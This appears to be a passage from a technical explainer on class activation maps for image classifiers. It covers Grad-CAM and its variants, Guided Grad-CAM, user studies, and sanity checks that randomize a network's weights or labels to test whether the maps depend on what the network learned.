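Grad-CAM works at any convolutional layer, but the maps for "tiger cat" on AlexNet and VGG-16 got steadily worse as Selvaraju and colleagues moved from the last convolutional layer to earlier ones. Early layers have finer grids, but their channels respond to edges and textures that many classes share, and a single weight per channel cannot separate the cat's edges from those of the dog in the same image.

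Residual networks (ResNets) contain many more layers to choose from. They consist of blocks with shortcuts that carry each block's input past its filters, and a few downsampling steps divide the blocks into groups with different grid sizes. In a 200-layer ResNet, the maps located the cat and the dog correctly throughout the last group and changed little between neighboring layers. When Selvaraju and colleagues moved back past a downsampling step into an earlier group, the maps failed to locate the chosen class. They saw similar behavior in ResNets of 18 and 50 layers.

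ResNets end in global average pooling and one linear layer, so applying Grad-CAM to their last feature maps is the same as applying CAM followed by a ReLU. Computing the gradient is convenient but unnecessary, because the same weights can be read directly from the linear layer.

### Before or after the softmax

The original method uses the class score, but Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, note that some implementations take the gradient of the probability instead, which is easier to obtain when someone else supplies the network. This changes the map. Differentiating the softmax gives the channel weight

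$$\beta^c_k=P_c\sum_{c'\neq c}P_{c'}\big(\alpha^c_k-\alpha^{c'}_k\big)$$

where $P_c$ is the probability of class $c$. The weight now compares the class with each of its rivals, and the likeliest rivals count most. If "cat" and "dog" are the only classes in the small example, the weights for "cat" are proportional to 0.75 and −0.625. The map then shows the evidence for a cat rather than a dog, in the same proportions as the Finer-CAM difference map of 12 and −10.

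The factor $P_c$ makes every weight tiny when class $c$ is improbable. The sum also makes the weights tiny when $P_c$ is close to 1, because the other classes' probabilities are then close to 0. Rescaling compensates for this as long as the computer stores the small numbers accurately.

Rescaling also hides how strong the evidence is. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a boxer dog and a cat, too slightly for a person to notice, until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer" about $10^{-20}$. The Grad-CAM maps for the two animals, computed from the class scores, still marked them correctly. Selvaraju and colleagues count this as robustness, but it also means that a map can mark the right region even when the network gives the class almost no probability.

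### Localization without retraining

The main comparison uses VGG-16 and the ImageNet validation images, with ten crops of each image instead of the single crop in the tests above. Each box surrounds the largest connected region where the map exceeds 15 percent of its maximum. The c-MWP method passes a probability down from the chosen class, layer by layer, and subtracts the corresponding result for the absence of that class. All figures are error rates in percent.

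| Method | Top-1 localization | Top-5 localization | Top-1 classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 56.51 | 46.41 | 30.38 |
| CAM, on the modified and retrained network | 57.20 | 45.14 | 33.40 |
| Input gradient | 61.12 | 51.46 | 30.38 |
| c-MWP | 70.92 | 63.04 | 30.38 |

Grad-CAM does slightly better than CAM with one guess and slightly worse with five. Its one-guess lead comes from classification, since Grad-CAM's unmodified network classifies 69.6 percent of images correctly, compared with 66.6 percent for CAM's retrained network. Among the images that each network classified correctly, CAM drew a correct box for 64.3 percent and Grad-CAM for 62.5 percent. With one guess, CAM's slightly better boxes did not make up for its lower classification accuracy.

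A second test, the pointing game, doesn't use boxes or thresholds on their size. In its usual form, a method receives the name of an object in the image and scores a hit if the highest point of its map lies on an object of that class. This form uses only classes present in the image, so it doesn't penalize a method that marks the same zebra for "zebra" and "bird" when there is no bird. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore computed maps for the network's five highest-scoring classes, whether or not they were present. A method could reject a class if the maximum of its map fell below a threshold, and rejecting an absent class counted as a hit.

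On a GoogLeNet trained further on COCO, a collection of photographs that usually show several objects, Grad-CAM scored 70.58 percent and c-MWP scored 60.30 percent. The score combines pointing at objects with detecting absent classes, so the ten-point lead alone does not show that Grad-CAM points more accurately.

### Captions and questions about images

Step 3 can use the gradient of any number that the network computes differentiably from its feature maps. Selvaraju and colleagues used this to explain a captioning system in which VGG-16 processes the photograph and a second network writes a sentence one word at a time. They took the gradient of the caption's log probability with respect to VGG-16's last convolutional layer. For a caption about people flying kites, the map marked every kite and every person, though most were small. For a caption that mentioned a man and a pizza, the map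 marked both but not a nearby woman, whom the caption did not mention.

The Grad-CAM paper also compares a captioning model's maps with the output of DenseCap, a system trained to draw boxes on an image and describe what each contains. When the captioning model was given DenseCap's descriptions, its Grad-CAM maps for them matched the boxes, although it had been trained only on whole images and their captions.

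In visual question answering, a network receives an image and a question and chooses among about 1,000 answers, so Grad-CAM uses the score of an answer in place of the class score. In one example, the question asked for the color of a fire hydrant, and the photograph showed a red hydrant with a yellow cap. The map for "red" marked the lower part, the map for "yellow" marked the cap, and the map for "yellow and red" covered the whole hydrant. In another example, a system built on AlexNet correctly answered "tennis ball" when asked what a person was hitting, but the map did not mark the ball. The system had apparently inferred the answer from the rest of the scene.

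As a broader check, Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps with where people looked to answer the same questions, using 1,374 image-question pairs. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps order the regions identically and 0 if their orders are unrelated, averaged 0.136. This agreement is statistically above chance but weak, and agreement with people does not measure faithfulness.

### Other ways to weight the feature maps

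Most later variants keep the weighted sum and change how the weights arise. Grad-CAM++ (2017) was meant to improve maps of images with several objects of the same class. It replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients alone:

$$\sum_{i,j}\frac{1}{2+g^k_{ij}\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}}\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big(g^k_{ij}\big),\qquad g^k_{ij}=\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Lerma and Lucas found that the fraction has almost no effect. For a sample image on VGG-16, the second term in the denominator mostly lay between −0.2 and 0.15, so the fraction stayed between about 0.48 and 0.53. Results were similar for ten thousand more images, except in rare cases when the denominator came close to zero and the fraction reached values as extreme as −1.4 million. They also argue that the fraction's derivation is unsound, because it starts from one equation per class with far more unknowns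 than equations.

To see what the fraction contributes, they built a version of Grad-CAM that drops negative gradients before averaging. They multiplied each image by its rescaled map, which darkens the regions where the map has low values, and compared the probabilities the network gave the correct class. Over 4,219 images, the probabilities were on geometric average 1.24 times as high with Grad-CAM++ as with Grad-CAM, and 1.16 times as high with the simple version. When they used gradients of the probability, the factors were 1.27 and 1.25. Most of the benefit of Grad-CAM++ on this measure therefore comes from dropping the negative gradients.

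XGrad-CAM, which *Axiom-based Grad-CAM* (2020) introduced, repairs the average more directly. It gives each gradient a weight proportional to the activation at the same position:

$$\sum_{i,j}\frac{A^k_{ij}}{\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}}\;g^k_{ij}$$

XGrad-CAM ignores gradients where the feature map is inactive. In the example that left Grad-CAM blank, only the top left corner is active, so the weight is 1 and the map has the correct value of 4 there. Before the ReLU, the values in an XGrad-CAM map add up to the total of every gradient times its activation. In a network built from ReLUs, that total equals the class score apart from a term for the biases, so XGrad-CAM nearly restores CAM's additive property.

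Other variants address the problem that the gradient can be near zero even when an image contains abundant evidence for a class. A little more evidence may barely change the score, although removing the evidence would change it a great deal. *Integrated Grad-CAM* (Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and colleagues, 2021) argues that the averaged gradient therefore underestimates the importance of feature maps, and adds up gradients along a path between a baseline image and the real one.

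*Ablation-CAM* (Desai and Ramaswamy, 2020) avoids gradients. It sets one feature map at a time to zero and bases that map's weight on the resulting drop in the class score. In the cat and dog example, removing channel 1 lowers the cat score from 1 to −1. Dividing this drop of 2 by the channel's total activation of 4 gives 0.5, the same as the Grad-CAM weight. *Axiom-based Grad-CAM* points out that Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM and Ablation-CAM give the same result on the last layer of a network with global average pooling. They differ only where the later layers are more complicated.

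*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) also measures an effect on the output, but it changes the image instead of the feature maps. It enlarges a feature map to the size of the image, rescales it to run from 0 to 1, and multiplies the image by it, so that only the regions where the feature map is active stay bright. The feature map's weight is the output for the class on this masked image, compared with the output on a baseline image. The paper includes examples in which Grad-CAM's weights rank feature maps wrongly by this standard. In one example with three feature maps, the one for an animal's head had the largest Grad-CAM weight, but keeping only the head raised the class output the least.

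The choice between scores and probabilities also affects Score-CAM. On an image that VGG-16 classified as a dog, Wang and colleagues' Score-CAM map for "tiger cat" covered both the dog and the cat when they used class scores, but only the cat when they used probabilities. This fits the calculation above, since a region that also supports a rival class counts for less when probabilities are used.

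Wang and colleagues kept only the half of each image with the highest map values and measured how far the probability of the class fell. Over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, the average drop was 31.5 percent for Score-CAM, 45.5 for Grad-CAM++ and 47.8 for Grad-CAM. However, the test favors Score-CAM because Score-CAM sets its weights by masking the image in much the same way.

Both gradient-free methods are slow. VGG-16 has 512 feature maps in its last convolutional layer, so each method requires about 512 extra forward passes per image, although Ablation-CAM can start its passes at the altered layer. *Cluster-CAM* (2023) reduces the number of passes by grouping similar feature maps and testing one group at a time. According to Eshghi and colleagues, ReciproCAM, which alters positions in the feature maps instead of whole maps, runs 148 times faster than Score-CAM.

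LayerCAM gives up the single weight per feature map. As Eshghi and colleagues describe it, each activation has its own weight, the gradient at the same position if that is positive and zero otherwise:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\big(g^k_{ij}\big)\,A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

LayerCAM can count an early edge-detecting channel's activations on the cat without counting those on the dog, so it can combine the fine grids of early layers with the class evidence of late ones. It is mainly used to produce rough masks for training segmentation networks.

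| Method | What sets the weight of a feature map | Computation after the first forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | One partial backward pass |
| Grad-CAM++ | Positive gradients, nearly a plain average | One partial backward pass |
| XGrad-CAM | Average gradient, weighted by activation | One partial backward pass |
| Ablation-CAM | Drop in the score without the feature map | One partial forward pass per feature map |
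| Score-CAM | Output for the image masked by the feature map | One forward pass per feature map |
| LayerCAM | A separate positive gradient at each position | One partial backward pass |

### Maps that barely differ between classes

Grad-CAM separates a cat from a dog beside it, but a network's two highest-scoring classes are often two possible labels for the same object. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested whether the maps for those two classes differ. They sampled 1,000 ImageNet validation photographs for each of four networks and kept those the network classified correctly. For each photograph, they took the highest-valued 5 percent of pixels in each map and measured the overlap between the two sets. A method passed if a statistical test showed that the median overlap was below 50 percent.

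| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Ablation-CAM | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| LayerCAM | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Score-CAM | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| CASE | pass | pass | pass | pass |

Grad-CAM passed only on DenseNet, and that result depends on the layer used. Williamson and colleagues first used the last convolution, where fewer than 20 channels were active on average. In DenseNet-201 that layer has only 32 channels, which join 1,888 others before the classifier, so maps computed from it leave out most of the evidence. When the researchers switched to the normalization layer that combines all the channels, Grad-CAM failed on DenseNet too, as did every other method except Score-CAM and CASE.

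A map can fail the test and still be faithful. If a network recognizes two terrier breeds mainly by the head, faithful maps for both breeds should mark the same head. Approximation errors in the channel weights are also an unlikely cause of failure on ResNet, where Grad-CAM's average is exact for the last feature maps. Rosenfeld and Ullman had already found heavy overlap between CAM maps for competing actions. The problem is more in how people interpret the map. A map for "Lakeland terrier" shows evidence for that class, but much of that evidence may support other terriers equally well.

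CASE, the method that Williamson and colleagues propose, removes the shared evidence from the gradient. It first finds the three classes that the network most often confuses with the chosen class on a separate set of images, and averages their gradients. If $\gamma$ is the gradient of the chosen class, written as one long list of numbers, and $\bar\gamma$ is the average for the confused classes, CASE builds its map from

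$$\gamma^{\perp}=\gamma-\frac{\langle\gamma,\bar\gamma\rangle}{\lVert\bar\gamma\rVert^2}\,\bar\gamma$$

The fraction measures how much of $\bar\gamma$ the gradient contains, and the subtraction removes that amount. For example, suppose two breeds both have a weight of 1 on a channel for dog bodies, but on a channel for pointed ears the first has a weight of 0.5 and the second has 0. Subtracting the part of the first breed's weights that it shares with the second leaves 0 for bodies and 0.5 for ears, so the map marks only the ears.

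The calculation relies on confused classes having similar gradients. In the earlier example, the cat and dog gradients point in nearly opposite directions, so the fraction is negative and the formula adds some of the dog gradient to the cat's. The cat map would have 0.92 in the cat's corner and 0.62 in the dog's, making it less specific than the plain Grad-CAM map. Choosing contrasting classes that the network actually confuses should make such cases uncommon.

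Maps can also pass the overlap test without explaining anything, since two maps of random pixels would share about 5 percent of their top pixels. Williamson and colleagues therefore also erased the top 5 percent of pixels and measured how much the probability of the correct class fell. On ResNet it fell by 0.141 for CASE and 0.136 for Grad-CAM, which was not a significant difference. On VGG it fell by 0.132 for CASE, significantly less than the 0.154 for LayerCAM and 0.147 for Score-CAM. CASE makes maps more specific to a class with little or no loss on this erasure test for most of these networks, but the pixels that distinguish a class from competing classes are not always the ones that support it most.

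Finer-CAM pursues the same goal more simply, by using the difference between two class scores. With Grad-CAM, each channel weight becomes $\alpha^c_k-\alpha^{d}_k$ for a reference class $d$. For the two breeds, this again leaves only the ears. Eshghi and colleagues report that the change improved localization on photographs of birds and cars for Grad-CAM, LayerCAM and Score-CAM. The method depends on choosing a reference class that looks similar to the target, because otherwise the two classes share little evidence that could cancel out.

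### Transformers

Vision transformers use tokens instead of convolutional feature maps. They divide the image into patches and represent each patch by a token, a list of numbers that every layer updates. The tokens form a grid when arranged by position, and each entry in the list can serve as a channel. The weighted sum then has the same form as before, but Eshghi and colleagues argue that the change is substantive. A transformer's attention step lets every token draw on every other, so a token in a late layer may hold information from distant parts of the image.

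Many of these networks also compute the class scores from an extra class token that doesn't correspond to any patch. The last layer's output patch tokens then have no effect on the scores, so their gradients are zero and a Grad-CAM map must use an earlier layer.

The attention weights, which control how much each token draws on the others, already form a map that could be used instead of Grad-CAM's, but a token can receive a lot of attention without affecting the class. Chefer, Gur and Wolf instead carry relevance backward from the class score through the attention steps and the connections that bypass them. This requires access to the network's internals and separate rules for each kind of component. TS-CAM combines attention with class information from the patch tokens, and Prompt-CAM trains a small set of extra inputs for each class so that the attention reveals fine distinctions.

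CLIP matches images with text and has no fixed list of classes, so the map explains the similarity between an image and a phrase, and it can change with the wording. Score-CAM can need thousands of forward passes per image on CLIP. The variant gScoreCAM uses gradients to select the most promising channels and runs Score-CAM only on those, which makes it about eight times faster with similar localization.

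Some recent methods refine the maps with a second model, such as the Segment Anything Model. Eshghi and colleagues caution that the result partly reflects what the second model learned. If the second model extends a patch on a dog's head to the outline of the whole dog, the outline is not evidence that the classifier used the body.

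## Adding pixel detail with Guided Grad-CAM

A Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" highlights the cat and not the dog beside it, but it is too coarse to show whether the cat's stripes mattered. On VGG-16, each of the map's 14 by 14 positions covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels, so narrower stripes disappear. Guided backpropagation shows fine detail but highlights both the cat and the dog. To get a map that is both detailed and specific to the chosen class, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the two maps and called the result Guided Grad-CAM.

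### Three backward rules at a ReLU

Ordinary backpropagation, the deconvolutional network and guided backpropagation differ only in how they pass a signal back through ReLUs. All three handle convolutional layers in the same way. Simonyan and colleagues showed that the first two also agree at max pooling, where the signal returns to the position that held the maximum.

Suppose a ReLU receives the value $y$ in the forward pass, and a signal $R$ reaches it from the layer above in the backward pass. The signal $T$ that continues downward is

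$$T=\begin{cases}\mathbf 1[y>0]\;R & \text{ordinary backpropagation}\\[2pt] \mathbf 1[R>0]\;R & \text{deconvolutional network}\\[2pt] \mathbf 1[y>0]\;\mathbf 1[R>0]\;R & \text{guided backpropagation}\end{cases}$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it does not.

The rule for ordinary backpropagation follows from calculus. When $y$ is negative, the ReLU outputs zero and a slight change in $y$ has no effect, so the signal stops. When $y$ is positive, both positive and negative signals pass through.

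Zeiler and Fergus instead wanted to reconstruct the activity in each layer from the layer above. They reasoned that a valid reconstruction shouldn't contain negative values, since activations are never negative after a ReLU. Their rule removes negative signals regardless of whether the unit was active for the image.

Springenberg and colleagues combined the two conditions in guided backpropagation, which passes a signal through a unit only if the signal is positive and the unit was active. They dropped negative signals because these belong to units that lower the output under study, and they wanted to show what raises it.

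The table applies the rules to four units.

| Unit | Input $y$ | Signal from above $R$ | Ordinary backpropagation | Deconvolutional network | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | −4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −2 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| D | −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | | −2 | 7 | 2 |

If one pixel feeds all four units with a weight of 1, each of the three methods assigns that pixel the sum in the last row. The true gradient is −2, so making the pixel slightly brighter lowers the class score. Guided backpropagation gives +2 because it leaves out unit B, through which the pixel lowers the score. The deconvolutional network gives 7, mostly from unit C, which was inactive and had no influence on the score.

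Guided backpropagation can get the sign of a pixel's effect wrong. Its maps can still contain negative values because the last step before the image is a convolution with some negative weights, and no ReLU follows it. Nie and colleagues point out that the three methods would give identical maps in a purely linear network. Every difference between them therefore comes from how they treat ReLUs.

Springenberg and colleagues needed a new rule because their network had no max pooling. The deconvolutional network gets much of its information about a particular image from the recorded positions of the maxima, and without them it produced no sharp, recognizable structure for the higher layers. Guided backpropagation gets this information from the pattern of active and inactive ReLUs instead. Its maps were also cleaner on a network trained with max pooling. But Springenberg and colleagues compared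 how the maps looked, and a clean map is not necessarily an accurate account of the network.

### Multiplying the two maps

Guided Grad-CAM takes five steps.

1. Run the image through the network once and choose a class $c$.
2. Compute the Grad-CAM map for $c$ at the last convolutional layer, using ordinary gradients.
3. Enlarge this map to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation.
4. Start again from the same class score and run guided backpropagation through every layer down to the image. This gives three values per pixel, one for each color.
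5. Multiply the three values at each pixel by the enlarged Grad-CAM value there.

If $\hat L^c_{xy}$ is the enlarged Grad-CAM map at pixel $(x,y)$ and $B^c_{xyq}$ is the guided backpropagation value for color $q$, the result is

$$G^c_{xyq}=\hat L^c_{xy}\,B^c_{xyq}$$

Guided Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and two backward passes, a partial one for Grad-CAM and a complete one for guided backpropagation. It keeps the backward passes separate because using the guided rule in Grad-CAM would weaken its ability to tell classes apart.

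A small example for "tiger cat" shows what each factor contributes.

| Place in the image | Enlarged Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of a stripe on the cat | 0.9 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Plain fur between the stripes | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| The dog's eye | 0.05 | 6 | 0.3 |

Grad-CAM's map is too coarse to separate the stripe from the fur beside it, and guided backpropagation gives the dog's eye a higher value than the stripe. Only the stripe stands out when the two maps are multiplied, because Grad-CAM selects the region and guided backpropagation supplies the detail inside it.

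Almost none of the fine detail can come from Grad-CAM. When bilinear interpolation enlarges a grid 16 times, adjacent pixels in a row differ by at most a sixteenth of the largest difference between neighboring grid points, which is too gradual a change to produce the outline of an ear. The interpolation also blurs the border of the selected region. If one grid point on the cat has the value 1 and the next, on the dog, has 0, the pixels halfway between them have 0.5, and any detail of the dog's fur there appears at half strength.

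Guided Grad-CAM cannot recover evidence that Grad-CAM missed, because the product is zero wherever either map is zero. If canceling gradients leave the Grad-CAM map blank, the combined map is blank too. The opposite mistake, marking a region that the network did not use, may be harder to notice because guided backpropagation can fill that region with crisp edges that make it look more convincing.

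Guided Grad-CAM shows that the cat in the selected region has stripes, but not that the stripes raised the score for "tiger cat". Selvaraju and colleagues write that it identifies stripes, pointy ears and eyes as important features of a tiger cat. However, the guided map barely changes with the class, so the stripes probably appear in it whichever class one chooses. A Grad-CAM map for an unstriped breed of cat would mark much the same animal, and the combined map would then show stripes for that breed too. To establish that the stripes raised the score, one would have to remove them and measure how the score changes.

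A deconvolutional network can supply the pixel detail in place of guided backpropagation. Selvaraju and colleagues found the results similar but preferred guided backpropagation because the deconvolutional maps had artifacts and were generally noisier.

They also measured how tightly the combined map concentrates on a region, using the captioning system and the DenseCap boxes described earlier. For each of five descriptions per image, they divided the average map value inside its box by the average outside. A uniform map would score 1. Guided backpropagation scored 2.32, Grad-CAM 3.27 and Guided Grad-CAM 6.38. Multiplication alone could account for most of this gain. If the two maps varied independently inside the box and outside it, their product would score 2.32 times 3.27, or about 7.6. The higher score therefore doesn't mean that the combined map contains information about the network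 that the separate maps lack.

### Telling two classes apart

The study in which 43 online workers chose which of two objects a map depicted also included the combined maps. Selvaraju and colleagues selected photographs that contained exactly two of the object categories labeled in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of everyday scenes. They trained VGG-16 and AlexNet further on this collection. For each of 90 pairs of an image and a category, they made four maps, one with each method in the table below, and collected nine ratings per map.

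The workers, whom they recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, saw only the maps and not the original photographs.

| Method | Correct answers, percent |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 44.44 |
| Deconvolutional network | 53.33 |
| Deconvolutional network multiplied by Grad-CAM | 60.37 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 61.23 |

An earlier version of the Grad-CAM paper gives 61.23 percent for both combinations, but 60.37 percent fits better with its statement that Guided Grad-CAM performed best.

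Multiplying by Grad-CAM raised the share of correct answers by 16.8 percentage points for guided backpropagation and by 7 for the deconvolutional network. This is good evidence that the coarse map adds information about the class. But workers still chose the wrong category for almost four in ten Guided Grad-CAM maps, so the maps were still hard to read.

The difference between the two combinations is negligible. Each method received 810 ratings, and the percentages correspond to 496 correct answers for Guided Grad-CAM and 489 for the deconvolutional version. Guided backpropagation alone scored below the guessing rate of 50 percent, which may also be chance. Ratings of the same map are likely to agree, so 810 ratings of 90 maps provide less information than ratings of 810 separate maps would.

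The study did not include plain Grad-CAM. Without the photograph beneath it, a coarse map is a blurred patch that could belong to either object, so the comparison would have been unfair. Because plain Grad-CAM was left out, the result supports adding Grad-CAM to a pixel-level map but does not show whether someone who already has a Grad-CAM map laid over the photograph learns more from the added detail.

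The correct answer in this task was the category for which the researchers had computed the map. A worker could recognize a cat from its outline, whether the network had relied on the cat's head, its stripes or the sofa beneath it. The study therefore measured how readable the maps were and how well they isolated the named object, not how faithfully they showed what the network had relied on.

### Choosing the better of two networks

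In a second study, Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether the maps help people judge which of two networks to trust more. They compared VGG-16 with AlexNet, again after further training on PASCAL VOC 2007. VGG-16 was more accurate, with a mean average precision of 79.09 against AlexNet's 69.20. This measure is higher when a network ranks images that contain an object above those that don't.

The researchers used only images for which both networks gave the correct answer, so the workers couldn't judge by the predictions. Each of the 54 workers saw one map from each network, along with the name of the predicted object, and rated how reliable the networks were relative to each other on a scale from −2 to 2. A score of 2 meant that VGG-16 was clearly more reliable, 1 that it was slightly more reliable, and 0 that the two were equal. Negative scores favored AlexNet. VGG-16 was "model 1" about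 half the time, to guard against a preference for whichever came first.

The average rating was 1.00 with guided backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM. Both averages favor the more accurate network, so the workers could identify it from the maps. Selvaraju and colleagues describe the 1.27 as a judgment that VGG-16 is clearly more reliable, but it is closer to the rating for "slightly" than to the one for "clearly".

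Adding Grad-CAM raised the rating by only 0.27, so most of the preference was already there without it. Workers may have preferred the network whose pictures looked sharper or more complete, which need not reflect what it had learned. The study doesn't rule this out, because it compared only one pair of networks and VGG-16 was always the right choice. A fairer test of the maps would include pairs in which the less accurate network produces the better-looking pictures.

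The task also differs from the decision most users face. The ratings can help someone choose between two networks, but users usually have one network and need to know whether to accept a particular answer, which may be wrong. Every answer in this study was right, so the ratings don't show whether Guided Grad-CAM would help someone catch an error.

Neither study tested whether the fine detail depends on the learned weights. A map that only traced the edges in the selected part of a photograph could still help a worker recognize a cat and look trustworthy. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing the trained weights with random ones. They found that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps barely changed.

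## Testing whether a map depends on the learned weights

A map may highlight the edges in a photograph even if the network hasn't learned to recognize what the photograph shows. To separate the effect of the photograph from the effect of training, Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from a trained network with maps from a network whose weights they had randomized and, in a second test, with maps from a network trained on randomized labels.

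### Randomizing the weights

The weight test takes five steps.

1. Choose a trained network, an image and a class, compute the map and store it.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and leave every other layer alone.
3. Compute the map again for the same image and class, and measure how similar it is to the stored one.
4. Randomize the next layer down as well, keeping the layers above it random, and repeat step 3. Continue until no trained layer is left.
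5. Average the similarities over many images, separately for each depth of randomization.

This cumulative version is called cascading randomization. The independent version randomizes one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in all the others, which shows how much the map depends on that layer. Adebayo and colleagues drew the random weights from a normal distribution with its tails cut off, and got the same results with a uniform distribution.

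After step 2, the network can no longer distinguish a bird from a bus, although its feature maps are intact. A map that explains why the trained network predicted "bird" should therefore change. For example, in a linear model with the score $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, the gradient map is $(w_1,w_2)$, so changing the weights changes the map.

A map that stays the same when the weights are randomized cannot help anyone debug what the network learned. If a trained network and a random one produce the same map, a sound network and one that relies on the wrong evidence might also produce the same map. The test can therefore rule out a method, but passing it does not show that the method's maps are faithful. A program that ignored the network and drew new random pixels each time would also pass.

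For ImageNet, Adebayo and colleagues used Inception v3, which has a top-5 accuracy of 93.9 percent. They randomized it in 17 blocks, including the biases and the variables of the normalization layers. They also used two small networks, one with two convolutional layers and one with only fully connected layers. They trained both on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on Fashion MNIST, a collection of small grayscale pictures of clothing in the same format. Grad-CAM needs a convolutional layer, so it can't be applied to the fully connected network.

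### Randomizing the labels

The second test leaves the training procedure intact but gives it nothing sensible to learn.

1. Train a network on the correct labels.
2. Shuffle the labels among the training images, so that a picture of a 3 may carry the label 7.
3. Train a second network of the same design on the shuffled labels until it gets more than 95 percent of the training images "right".
4. Compute maps from both networks for the same test images and compare them.

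The second network can reach 95 percent only by memorizing, and on new images it does no better than guessing. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If a scan's map looks the same after such training, the original map cannot have explained how the scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

This argument is weaker than the one for random weights. A NeurIPS reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues' paper pointed out that the features that help a network classify an image may also help it memorize the image. A digit's strokes help with both, so a faithful map could mark them in both networks. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object more broadly that the choice of image task can determine whether a method appears to fail.

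### Measuring how much a map changed

Adebayo and colleagues scaled each map to lie between −1 and 1, then compared the maps using four similarity measures, each of which misses certain differences.

Two of them are rank correlations. Each pixel gets a rank in each map, from the lowest value to the highest. If $d_p$ is the difference between the two ranks of pixel $p$, and $n$ is the number of pixels, the correlation without ties is

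$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_p d_p^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

One version ranks the signed values and the other ranks the absolute values, and the results can differ sharply. Suppose four pixels have the values 4, −3, 2 and −1 in the trained network's map and −4, −3, 2 and 1 after randomization. Their absolute values are identical, so the absolute version gives a correlation of 1, while the signed version gives −0.2.

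The absolute version therefore misses a complete change in which pixels count for or against the class. Both versions also ignore the size of the differences. Most pixels in a typical pixel-level map are close to zero, so reshuffling them can greatly lower the correlation even if the bright parts that a viewer notices stay in place.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows at the same place in the two maps. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, give a formula that multiplies two factors:

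$$\mathrm{SSIM}=b\,p,\qquad b=\frac{c_1+2mm'}{c_1+m^2+m'^2},\qquad p=\frac{c_2+2q}{c_2+v+v'}$$

Here $m$ and $m'$ are the mean values of the two windows, $v$ and $v'$ are their variances, $q$ is their covariance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants. The factor $b$ compares the windows' brightness, and $p$ compares their patterns.

Noise pushes the second factor toward zero. For maps scaled from −1 to 1, the usual value of $c_2$ is 0.0036, so the second factor is about 0.02 for two unrelated noisy windows with a variance of 0.1 each. Binder and colleagues prove that uncorrelated noise gives the lowest expected SSIM when the average levels are fixed and negative covariance is ruled out. A noisy map may therefore seem sensitive to the learned weights only because it is noisy. Flat windows can instead make a map seem insensitive, because when both variances are near zero, the second factor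 is close to 1 whatever the two networks have learned.

The last measure compares histograms of gradients (HOG). Here "gradient" means a change in brightness across the map, not the gradient of the class score. The measure divides each map into cells of 16 by 16 pixels, makes a histogram of the directions of the brightness changes in each cell, and correlates the two maps' histograms. The standard calculation doesn't distinguish a step from dark to light from a step from light to dark, so a map and its sign-reversed copy have a HOG correlation of 1. Any outline that both maps take from the photograph also raises the correlation.

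Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM and HOG only on ImageNet, because both were designed for natural images. To calibrate the measures, they compared input gradient maps for 50 ImageNet images with maps of random noise. All four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero. These averages are a useful baseline for noisy pixel-level maps, but they do not show how two unrelated coarse maps would score.

None of the measures has a natural pass mark. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) proposes an SSIM threshold for the version of the test that randomizes one layer at a time. The threshold comes from ratings in which people compared low-resolution images with high-resolution ones on a five-point scale. It is at least explicit, but people's judgments of degraded photographs may not apply to heatmaps.

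### What changed and what stayed the same

Both input gradients and Grad-CAM maps changed under cascading randomization. In Adebayo and colleagues' most prominent example, a photograph of a junco, a small bird, noise replaces the trained network's gradient map. One reviewer says both methods' maps changed drastically as soon as the top layer was randomized.

Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps hardly changed on any of the networks, even when every weight was random. Randomizing one layer at a time gave the same result. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the guided backpropagation map from an Inception v4 network trained to estimate a child's age from a bone X-ray with one from a copy whose weights were completely random. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable, so a doctor who found the first convincing would have had the same reason to trust the second.

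Two other pixel-level methods gave a split result. Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the value of its pixel. Integrated gradients instead averages the gradient along a path from a baseline image $\bar x$, usually black, to the real image $x$, and multiplies the average by the difference between the images:

$$(x-\bar x)\odot\int_0^1\frac{\partial S_c\big(\bar x+\alpha(x-\bar x)\big)}{\partial x}\,d\alpha$$

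The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. On Inception v3, the outline of the bird was still visible in both kinds of map after several blocks were randomized, and the absolute rank correlation, SSIM and HOG all stayed high. But the signed rank correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

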